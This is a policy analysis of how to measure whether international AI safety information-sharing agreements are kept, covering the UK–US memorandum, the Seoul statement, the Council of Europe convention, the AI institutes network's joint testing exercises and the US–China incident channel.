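# Measuring whether international agreements to share AI safety information are carried out

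## What the agreements promise and what would count as keeping them

Since late 2023, governments have made a series of agreements to share information about the safety of artificial intelligence. Most of that information is either the results of evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how it can fail, or warnings of incidents in which a system has caused harm or come close to it. AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, do much of the work. Britain launched the first around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month.

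A year after two governments sign an agreement to share AI safety information, an auditor, a parliamentary committee or one of the governments may have to judge whether they are carrying it out. What can be measured depends first on what the governments promised. Their signatures don't show whether they kept those promises, and a count of the messages they exchanged may mislead. Governments have had the same difficulty with biological weapons, disease outbreaks, air accidents, tax evasion and nuclear accidents, and in some of those fields they have decades of practice in measuring one another's compliance.

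### Five agreements

| Agreement | Parties | Legal force | What they are to share | Provision for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | United Kingdom, United States | Statement of intentions | Evaluation methods, research, information from all the institutes' activities | None in the official summary |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Ten countries and the European Union | Statement of intentions | Possibly information about models, evaluations and incidents | An intention to "report progress", with no date |
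| G7 Hiroshima Process, from 2023 | G7 governments; the code of conduct addresses companies | Voluntary | Companies' accounts of their safety practices | Reports that companies write about themselves |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding treaty, not yet in force | "Relevant and useful" information on AI's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law | Conference of the Parties; first report within two years |
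| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Political undertaking | Warnings of AI incidents | Further talks |

One promise in the table is easy to check. *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's summary of its memorandum with the United States, says the two institutes "intend to" carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The other promises are looser. The institutes will explore staff exchanges and will share information as far as national laws and contracts allow. The limit set by contracts is important because an institute may see an unreleased model only on terms agreed with the company, and those terms can prevent it from sharing a test result with its partner.

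The signatories at Seoul promised less. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring harms and incidents. A government that shared nothing would probably not breach this wording. The signatories also intend to report progress, but they name no body to receive the report. On the same day, a UK government press release announced an "agreement" that had "committed nations to work together" to launch a network of institutes, but the statement contains only a "shared ambition" to develop one. An assessor who relied on the press release would therefore be testing governments against a commitment they had not made.

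The main document of the Hiroshima Process is a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, so most of the conduct at issue is that of companies, and the governments' role is to encourage it. Governments endorsed the code again in the Seoul Declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The channel between the United States and China is the only one of the five between strategic rivals.

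### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Its own page on the convention, from the Council of Europe, calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field. In October 2026 it was not yet in force. The treaty database in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified. The Union did so on 15 May 2026, at a ministers' session in Chișinău that the Council of Europe (2026) reported. (Even a count of signatures needs some care. The Council's own list has 20 names and lacks Albania, which the Dutch database records as signing in June 2026.)

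The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified it in October 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, and the first national reports would have been due two years after it did.

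Signing has some legal weight in the meantime. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), Portfolio's Hungarian article on the stalled treaty, explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The article also uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for an instrument that is legally binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing, but the treaty's institutions have not started operating.

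If the convention enters into force, two of its articles will concern information sharing. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must describe what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors. Under Article 25, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the exchange should include the measures parties adopt to prevent or reduce those risks.

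Article 25 sets no deadline, threshold of seriousness or format, and it does not require parties to name a *contact point*, the office that sends and receives notices under an agreement. A party could also file a complete report under Article 24 without mentioning what it had sent under Article 25. The Conference will decide the format of the reports, so it could close this gap in its first year.

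The parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention may not much want to check whether it is being carried out. On its web page, the Council of Europe says the Conference of the Parties will determine how far they are implementing the convention, but the articles give the Conference a weaker role. Under them, the parties consult periodically, identify problems and make recommendations. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, those recommendations are not binding and the Conference has no fixed timetable for meeting. National bodies handle day-to-day oversight. These bodies must be independent and properly resourced, but they may sit inside a government department.

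Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research and development. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says the exemptions cover most private-sector activity and expects them to limit what the treaty can achieve. The security exemption is a particular problem for sharing safety information, because governments would probably class a model's most dangerous capabilities as a security matter.

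### Implementation, compliance, effectiveness

"Carrying out" an agreement can mean several things, which an assessor has to distinguish. *Implementation* means the laws, staff, procedures and actions a party uses to put a commitment into practice. *Compliance* means that what a party does matches what the agreement requires, whatever the cause. *Effectiveness* is how much an agreement changes behaviour or the problem, compared with having no agreement.

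A government can implement an agreement without complying with it, or the reverse. In a hypothetical agreement, two governments promise to warn each other of any serious AI incident within 72 hours. One of them passes a law, hires staff and opens a 24-hour contact office. When a serious incident occurs, its security ministry forbids the notice, so the government has implemented the agreement but failed to comply with it. A government with hardly any AI industry might set up nothing and still comply fully for years because it has no incidents to report.

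A government can comply with an ineffective agreement. For example, it may send every notice on time, but its engineers were already calling their counterparts abroad before the agreement was signed and would have kept doing so without it. An agreement can also be effective despite breaches. Suppose a government kept all its incidents secret before signing and now reports them ten days late. It breaches the agreement every time, but the other side learns of flaws it would otherwise never have heard about.

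The most worrying case is the *nominal commitment*, which a party has signed or even formally met while the conduct it was meant to change stays the same. The joint test in the UK–US memorandum could have become one. If the two institutes had picked a model that each had already tested alone and only put both sets of results in one document, they would have formally met the commitment.

### Five levels of evidence

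Assessors can look for evidence at five levels, which the invented 72-hour agreement again illustrates.

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A commitment definite enough for someone to break it | The clause with the 72-hour limit |
| Working machinery | Offices, staff, procedures and legal powers | A contact point that answers an unannounced test call |
| Use | Information that moves between the parties | Notices in the recipient's log |
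| Performance against what was owed | How much of the information due arrived, and how fast | Nine of ten serious incidents notified, most within 72 hours |
| Effect on the recipient | A decision that came out differently | The recipient patches a system or delays a launch |

Scholars of international regimes, who developed much of their method by studying environmental treaties, use a coarser division. They call the rules and institutions that an agreement produces its *output*, the change in the parties' conduct its *outcome*, and the change in the underlying problem its *impact*. Text and machinery are output. Use and performance are evidence of outcome, but an assessor can attribute them to the agreement only after asking what would have happened without it. Effect on the recipient is a step towards impact. A chemist can measure whether a river has become cleaner, but attributing a fall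 in AI accidents to a warning is much harder because a prevented accident leaves no record. The recipient's changed decision is therefore often the last effect an assessor can establish.

Evidence at one level does not prove the next. A staffed office may receive nothing, and a busy exchange may consist of material that both sides could have read on the internet. Stronger legal force also doesn't necessarily put an agreement at a higher level. In late 2026 the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty of the five, had little to show beyond its text, because its Conference could not yet exist. The memorandum between London and Washington is far weaker in law, but both governments had announced their institutes five months before they signed it, so there were bodies to carry it out from the first day.

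It also matters who supplies the evidence. In *self-assessment*, a party scores its own performance, which takes few resources but makes it easy to overstate the results. In *peer review*, experts from other parties assess a party's performance, usually against a published standard. *Verification* means checking a party's statements against evidence that the party does not control. AI incidents happen largely inside companies, so a government can tell its partners in good faith that it has nothing to report when incidents have occurred but nobody has told it about them.

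### What a good record of compliance is worth

*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) described a field of research that had recently revived, after decades in which most scholars of international relations thought power mattered far more than law. Much of the new work was optimistic about compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, its best-known authors, argued in the early 1990s that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time and that failures are seldom deliberate. In their account, treaty language is often vague enough for governments to honestly disagree about what it requires, some governments lack the money, staff or control over their own territory to do what they promised, and some commitments take years to carry out. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and regular review are more useful than punishment. *Enforcement and the Evolution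 of Cooperation* (Downs) later summarized this "managerial school" as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

The best-known answer is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They largely accepted that compliance was high and enforcement was rare, but wrote that the managerial school's policy conclusions suffered from "endogeneity and selection problems". The states that must obey a treaty also write it, and they tend to write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance with such treaties is no evidence that states would comply with more demanding ones without enforcement.

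Suppose two institutes would exchange 10 evaluation reports a year without an agreement. If they sign one that requires 10 and continue as before, compliance is 100% but the agreement has changed nothing. If it instead requires 30 and they exchange 20, compliance is only 67%, even though the number of reports has doubled. Downs and his co-authors called the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would do without it the *depth* of cooperation. They argued that the temptation to cheat grows with depth, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Ranking agreements by compliance rate will therefore favour shallow ones.

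Something close to the 100% case is visible in the convention's only ratification. In a declaration that the Dutch government's database reproduces, the European Union undertakes to apply the treaty's principles to private companies by means of its AI Act, a regulation dated 13 June 2024. The convention opened for signature twelve weeks later. As far as companies are concerned, then, the Union promised to do what its own law already laid down. It will very likely comply, and its compliance will say little about whether the treaty works. (The treaty might still matter later, if a future Union wished to repeal the Act and found that it had made a promise to outsiders.)

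The managerial school's diagnosis still fits the AI texts fairly well. Honest governments can disagree about what "as appropriate" requires, and a country with no institute cannot share evaluations even if it wants to. An assessor who finds that nothing arrived should ask whether the sender understood the duty and had the means to carry it out before accusing it of cheating. Downs and his co-authors have a fair rejoinder, though, which is that governments often choose to be vague. The governments that wrote "as appropriate" could have written a duty to notify within 72 hours if they had wanted one.

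The two accounts predict different effects from more staff, more training and a clearer text. If the obstacle is a lack of capacity and clarity, these changes should increase sharing of every kind of information. If the obstacle is the parties' own interests, they should increase only the sharing of harmless material. An assessor can therefore learn more from cases in which sharing put the sender at a disadvantage than from any number of exchanged methodology papers. Examples include sharing a bad test result for a national champion before its launch, or an incident inside a government's own systems.

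### Who signs

Downs and his co-authors studied what states agree to. A second source of error is which states agree, and the standard example comes from the International Monetary Fund. A member that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports or interest, and not to run several exchange rates at once. Members could delay accepting, and many kept their restrictions for decades under a transitional clause, so researchers could compare members that had accepted with those that had not.

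Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments less often than those that had not, even after she allowed for economic conditions. She concluded that the public legal promise itself deterred governments from restricting payments, because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors and other states.

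Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund had encouraged members to remove their restrictions before they accepted the article. The governments that accepted were therefore already able and willing to live without restrictions, and some of the reasons, such as a finance ministry's private conviction, appear in no dataset. To allow for such hidden differences, she estimated the decision to accept and the conduct that followed together in one statistical model. The apparent effect of the promise shrank a great deal. She concluded that the treaty had mainly *screened* governments and had done much less to *constrain* them.

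Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal. They matched governments that had accepted the article with governments that had not but were similar on the measured characteristics, and still found that acceptance made a difference. However, matching can only balance measured characteristics, and von Stein was largely worried about unmeasured ones. Her model's results, in turn, depend on assumptions about factors that nobody can observe. Neither side clearly won the dispute. I would put more weight on the general problem that parties to an agreement differ from non-parties before they sign than on either estimate.

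It is especially hard to tell whether the AI agreements cause cooperation. The United Kingdom and the United States declared their intention to work together on AI safety in November 2023, five months before the memorandum. If their institutes cooperated closely afterwards, the memorandum may have caused it, or the same mutual interest may have produced both. Simmons and von Stein had several decades of data on the Fund's many members to argue over, but the Seoul Statement has only eleven signatories, too few for any statistical method to show much. The remaining option is to look closely at timing, at whether a party's conduct changed after it signed, and at comparable exchanges with countries that did not sign.

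### Four reports, then twelve

Reports are the easiest thing to count once an agreement is running. Suppose governments sent 4 incident notices under an agreement in its first year and 12 in its second. Reporting would have tripled, but that alone wouldn't show that the agreement was working.

The official needs to know *reporting completeness*, the number of items reported divided by the number that should have been reported. A raw count of reports gives only the numerator, so it cannot show completeness. The denominator is usually unknown, which is called the *denominator problem*. Each row below produces the same two counts, 4 and 12.

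| What happened | Incidents, year 1 | Completeness, year 1 | Incidents, year 2 | Completeness, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents tripled | 10 | 40% | 30 | 40% |
| Reporting improved | 20 | 20% | 20 | 60% |
| Both rose | 10 | 40% | 20 | 60% |
| Reporting got worse | 8 | 50% | 48 | 25% |

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by completeness, the share of incidents reported. If reports triple, any combination of changes in incidents and completeness that multiplies to three could explain the increase. In the last row, incidents grew sixfold and completeness halved. The governments concealed or missed four incidents in the first year and 36 in the second, but the official would have made the same announcement.

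A fall in the number of reports can also be misread. A drop from 12 reports to 4 may mean that systems became safer, and a year with no reports may mean either that there were no incidents or that none were shared. Because AI use is spreading quickly, a reasonable default guess is that incidents are rising steadily, so a rising count is especially weak evidence that a larger share of them is being reported.

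*Timeliness* is the time from detecting an event or receiving a request to sending the information owed. Each notice can carry the two dates needed to calculate it, but this measure also leaves out information that was never sent. A government that reports four incidents within a day and hides six others has a short average delay, because the calculation excludes the hidden six.

To do better, an assessor needs a count of incidents that does not come from the reporting government, and a rule for what belongs in that count. The invented 72-hour agreement has such a rule if the parties have defined "serious". Article 25 of the convention has none. Nobody can list all the information that it would have been "appropriate" for a party to send, so the denominator is undefined as well as unknown. The parties would have to agree on a definition before anyone could calculate how well they were complying.

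## Sharing evaluations: the international network of AI institutes

The Seoul Statement of Intent required little of its signatories, but it led ten AI institutes and government offices to launch a network in November 2024. By July 2025, they had tested AI models together three times and published much of what they found. An assessor can compare this record with what the statement promised, although the members changed the network's stated purpose about a year after its launch.

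### A promise that changed

The signatories at Seoul intended to make their testing methods more compatible. In the text the UK government published, the steps they "may" take include sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, setting up shared technical resources and promoting good research security.

The governments that launched the network differed slightly from those that signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not become members, and Kenya filled the last membership place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Kenya had not signed at Seoul, but it joined the other members in a mission statement that affirmed the Seoul text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

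The United States was the network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from the standards agency that houses the American institute, lists four priorities, which are safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing". It sets no quantity or deadline for any of them. The easiest launch promise to check was the more than $11 million that governments and charities committed to research on AI-generated content, because an auditor could find out whether they paid it.

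In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and by June the American one was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The head of the South Korean institute, Korea AISI, told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, that the new names had stirred speculation about the network's direction. Slides from Korea AISI show that the network had no settled chair from the Paris summit in February until July.

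The members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, described the network's purpose as building shared understanding and recognised methods for measuring what advanced AI can do. It did not mention monitoring incidents or state whether the 2024 undertakings still stood.

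The network's score therefore depends on which statement of its purpose is used as the standard. The members have a mixed record against the Seoul list, because they have created evaluations together but their test reports and guidance do not deal with incidents. The same conduct looks close to complete against the purpose announced in December 2025, so using that standard would raise the members' score without any change in what they do. Downs and his co-authors warned that shallow agreements produce high compliance, and parties can get the same result by making an existing agreement shallower.

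The best remedy is probably to score conduct twice, once against the text as the parties adopted it and once against the current text. An assessor shouldn't accuse a government of breaching a promise that all the parties agreed to drop, but should record that they dropped it. This requires dated copies of the documents. Australia's web pages on the exercises of February and July 2025, which the government updated in June 2026, attribute both to the network under a name it did not have at the time. Someone who read only the current pages could conclude that the network had never been about safety institutes.

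### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Languages | Leaders | Members named as taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Three, with "input" from others |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking ability | 10 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Nine, plus US "input and analysis" on hacking |
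| July 2025 | Names withheld | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | 9 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Nine, without the United States |

For the first exercise, the three leading institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They ran it on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that some of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes wanted to study the process of joint testing.

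The institutes got different scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although both used the same model and the same worked examples in the prompt. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the model's final answer and to the limits they had set on output length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

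On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, mainly because the Americans had spent more effort on their prompts. So a government that receives only a score from a partner can't tell whether it reflects the model or the tester's methods. An assessor who counts shared evaluations should record whether the sender included the method, the code and the logs.

The second exercise tested models in the members' languages. Participants produced about 6,000 newly translated prompts in areas such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models, a third model graded the answers, and native speakers checked the grades. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, within roughly 10 to 15%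 of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Most results came from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo, urged the network to choose work in which collaboration achieves something the institutes could not achieve separately. The language tests fit that description well. Native speakers found errors in the automatic grades, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, and no single institute would probably have caught them in all ten languages.

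Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that in another strand, on hacking, Britain tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on an internal one that France had developed. The French benchmark is a small but important piece of evidence of sharing because Britain could not have downloaded it from the internet, as it could the public one, and had to get it from France.

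The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated tools the participants used so that an agent could attempt fraud without defrauding anyone. The data set had about 1,500 tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The highest safe rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. A few combinations of model and type of risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with a best of roughly 99% in the earlier conversation tests. The participants warned that the exercises differed in models, topics and size, so the comparison can only suggest that agents are harder to make safe. The two models used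 as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. They found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process led to almost no extra successes with these models. They also found faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks that agents failed, which may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

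Outsiders can use these lessons about method, but they can learn little about particular products. In the second exercise the participants named the models but anonymised the scores, and in the third they withheld the names as well. This is consistent with their stated aim of improving testing, but it also means that a regulator outside the network can't act on the finding that one agent was much less safe than another.

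There may have been a fourth exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul that July, doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence that none took place because the meeting was about other work.

### Members and participants

The United States helped lead the first exercise. The full report on languages from the second exercise does not list the United States as a participant, but Singapore AISI credited it with "input and analysis" on hacking. The British, Singaporean and Australian lists for the third exercise all omit it. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an American representative still attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver where the members presented the results. Kenya took part in the third exercise but is not on the department's list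 for the meeting.

The announcements of the exercises give no reason for the American absence. Korea AISI's slides mention the change of administration in Washington but don't link it to the absence. The United States may have withdrawn from the exercises for political reasons, or the American institute may have been short of staff while it was reorganising. The United States stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

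Sources also disagree about simpler facts. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part in the second and third exercises. That figure fits the second if one counts the American contribution on hacking and treats the EU as a country, but the reports on the third name only nine participants. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan among the leaders of the third exercise, while UK AISI names only Singapore and itself.

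Membership in the network, which some national indexes count as a sign of commitment, is weak evidence of participation, and participants do very different amounts of work. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France and South Korea ran variations of the tests, and Canada translated tasks and graded the answers. A table of who designed, ran, translated or checked each test would be more informative than a count of participating countries, and UK AISI's account contains nearly enough detail to build one.

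### Consensus and guidance

In February 2026 the network published eight areas of agreement about how to evaluate AI, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Most of this is ordinary good science that few evaluators would object to.

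One of the five open questions was what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, since a detailed account of a test can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. At Seoul, about 21 months earlier, the members had raised the possibility of sharing information about models and their risks, but they still hadn't settled what evaluators should disclose.

The first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July 2026. It is guidance for evaluators outside the company that built the model, and it covers existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, adversarial attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. A government worried about biological weapons or an escaped agent would rely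 heavily on the omitted tests. The members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance.

Some of the advice is specific enough to check. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions, typically 70 to 80% of the total, and take the final score from questions they kept separate. They should also keep full logs and run each question several times. An assessor could compare an institute's reports from before and after July 2026 to see whether these practices became more common.

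When British and American officials announced the consensus, they named no institute that had changed its own evaluations because of it. UK AISI also named none when it announced the guidance, which was less than three months old by October 2026. It would be hard to prove that the consensus influenced CAISI, because NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes it as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft on the same subject. If CAISI follows the consensus, it may only be continuing what it did before, much as the European Union would by applying its AI Act under the Council of Europe's convention.

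There is better evidence that the institutes learned from one exercise to the next. After the mismatched scores of November 2024, they agreed on prompts for the hacking tests before starting the next round, and Singapore AISI reported that this saved time. The second exercise relied on one judge model, and Seah and colleagues later used two.

### Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes both tested Llama with Singapore in the autumn of 2024, so within eight months of signing their memorandum they had arguably kept its promise of a joint test.

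In November 2024 the two institutes jointly evaluated the biological, cyber and software capabilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* In December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. Both are stronger evidence of cooperation than the Llama exercise because they were pre-deployment tests, which required a company to let two governments examine an unreleased model. But a joint report doesn't show how much of its raw data each institute gave the other.

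The network's guidance of July 2026 cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing evaluation logs, which is at least one sign that their relationship survived the changes of name. CAISI has also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine. That number could serve as a first denominator for calculating completeness, since the memorandum was to cover information from all the institutes' activities. An assessor would still have to learn how many of those results UK AISI received.

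It would also be difficult to tell which agreement led to an exchange. Britain and the United States belong to the network and also have their own memorandum. According to the Atlantic Council, the European Union and the United States announced in April 2024 that their offices would develop evaluation tools together. If an American engineer sends a test to a colleague in Brussels, the reason could be the network, the April 2024 plan, or a personal friendship.

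### What companies allow an institute to pass on

CDO Magazine reports that CAISI's agreements with companies provide for tests before and after release, and that they build on earlier partnerships that were renegotiated to follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Agreements of this kind can limit what an institute may tell a foreign partner. A company may forbid the institute to share anything before the model's release, or require it to ask permission each time. It may allow a summary but not the prompts that broke the model's safeguards. Companies have good reasons for such terms, because a leaked report could reveal a trade secret or a weakness they haven't yet fixed. But a partner government may need the information most in the weeks before release, when a warning could still change the launch.

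Such contracts take precedence over the British and American memorandum, so neither institute has to share a result that a contract protects. This can have a large effect on measurement. Suppose an institute evaluates 20 models in a year, contracts prevent it from sharing 12 of the results, and it sends its partner 6 of the remaining 8. It has shared 75% of the results it was required to share, but only 30% of all its results. An assessor should publish both figures, because the difference between them shows the effect of the contracts.

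Involving both governments from the start can avoid the problem. When the American institute announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British partner, and the joint tests followed within months. Open-weight models also avoid the problem, since nobody needs permission to test them, but this means a partner can test them without help.

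The network has mostly discussed what evaluators should publish. In July 2026 the Canadian institute argued for as much transparency as possible, combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold, for example, test questions about chemical or biological weapons and insights into how to break a model's safeguards. This is sensible for a public report, but a trusted partner would probably want the withheld material, and governments need separate rules for sharing it.

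### The network on the five levels of evidence

| Level | Public evidence by October 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Statements of intent and a purpose that changed in 2025 | A duty definite enough to break |
| Working machinery | A coordinator, regular meetings, common testing software | A public procedure for confidential exchange |
| Use | Three exercises; shared code, logs and benchmarks; two joint pre-deployment tests | The volume of private exchange |
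| Performance against what was owed | None that anyone can calculate | An agreed amount owed |
| Effect on the recipient | Singapore's corrected score; better methods in later exercises | A launch, safeguard or policy that changed because of shared results |

The network is strongest on use. Its members have exchanged technical material, and in one small but clear case, Singapore's institute corrected its mathematics score because of what its partners showed it. Nobody could calculate a rate of performance, even with access to all the members' correspondence, because the members never set an amount that they owed one another.

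A gap in the right-hand column means there is "no public evidence" of an exchange, which is different from evidence that none took place. How much an assessor can infer from a gap depends on how likely the institutes were to publicize an exchange if one happened.

The organisers of the July 2025 exercise had good reason to name the United States if it had taken part, so its absence from all the lists is fairly good evidence that it was not a formal participant. The institutes would probably also have announced a fourth exercise, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that there wasn't one. The lack of a public report of a warning about an unreleased model is only weak evidence that no warning was given, because both governments and the company would normally want to keep it confidential.

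Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that an event happened. If institutes announce 90% of their joint exercises, hearing nothing should lower the probability that there was one to about 9%. If they announce only 10% of their confidential warnings, hearing nothing should lower the probability of a warning to only about 47%.

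## Incident alerts between governments: the US-China channel

The institutes' network mostly connects friendly governments, which exchange test results when they choose to. The United States and China, which are rivals, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A warning should be easier to measure than an exchange of testing methods because it has a sender, a recipient and a time. By late November, though, the only public promise with a deadline was to meet again.

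### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president. The idea revived with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

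The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, around the trade talks that preceded Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, lead the dialogue. The dialogue has therefore had senior leadership from the start, but the two men also lead the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

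On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet, and China published its own version the next day.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. The words "promptly" and "serious" went beyond what the governments had published in September, although one official's speech does not bind the other government.

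Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement therefore doesn't meet even the first of the five levels of evidence, which is a written text.

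### Two versions of the September agreement

The September agreement has two texts, which differ in a few words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
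| The channel | They agreed "to establish" it | They agree "to establish" it |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) presents the term as one both leaders agreed to use, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Beijing either ignored the agreement within a day or never thought it had made one. The difference in wording would probably not matter in a crisis, since Trump means AI in general. It could matter in a binding text, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government that didn't want to disclose an incident could argue that an ordinary model fell outside the agreement.

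The deadline for the next session has at least four versions. China's Commerce Ministry put it at "before the end of November", while UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said the two sides had agreed on the fourth quarter. A session held in December would miss the ministry's deadline but meet the one UDN reported.

| Version | Session on 15 October | Session on 27 November | Session on 10 December |
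|---|---|---|---|
| White House: "by November" | Kept | Kept only if "by" includes the month itself | Broken |
| State Council: "in November" | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| Commerce Ministry: "before the end of November" | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| UDN: fourth quarter | Kept | Kept | Kept |

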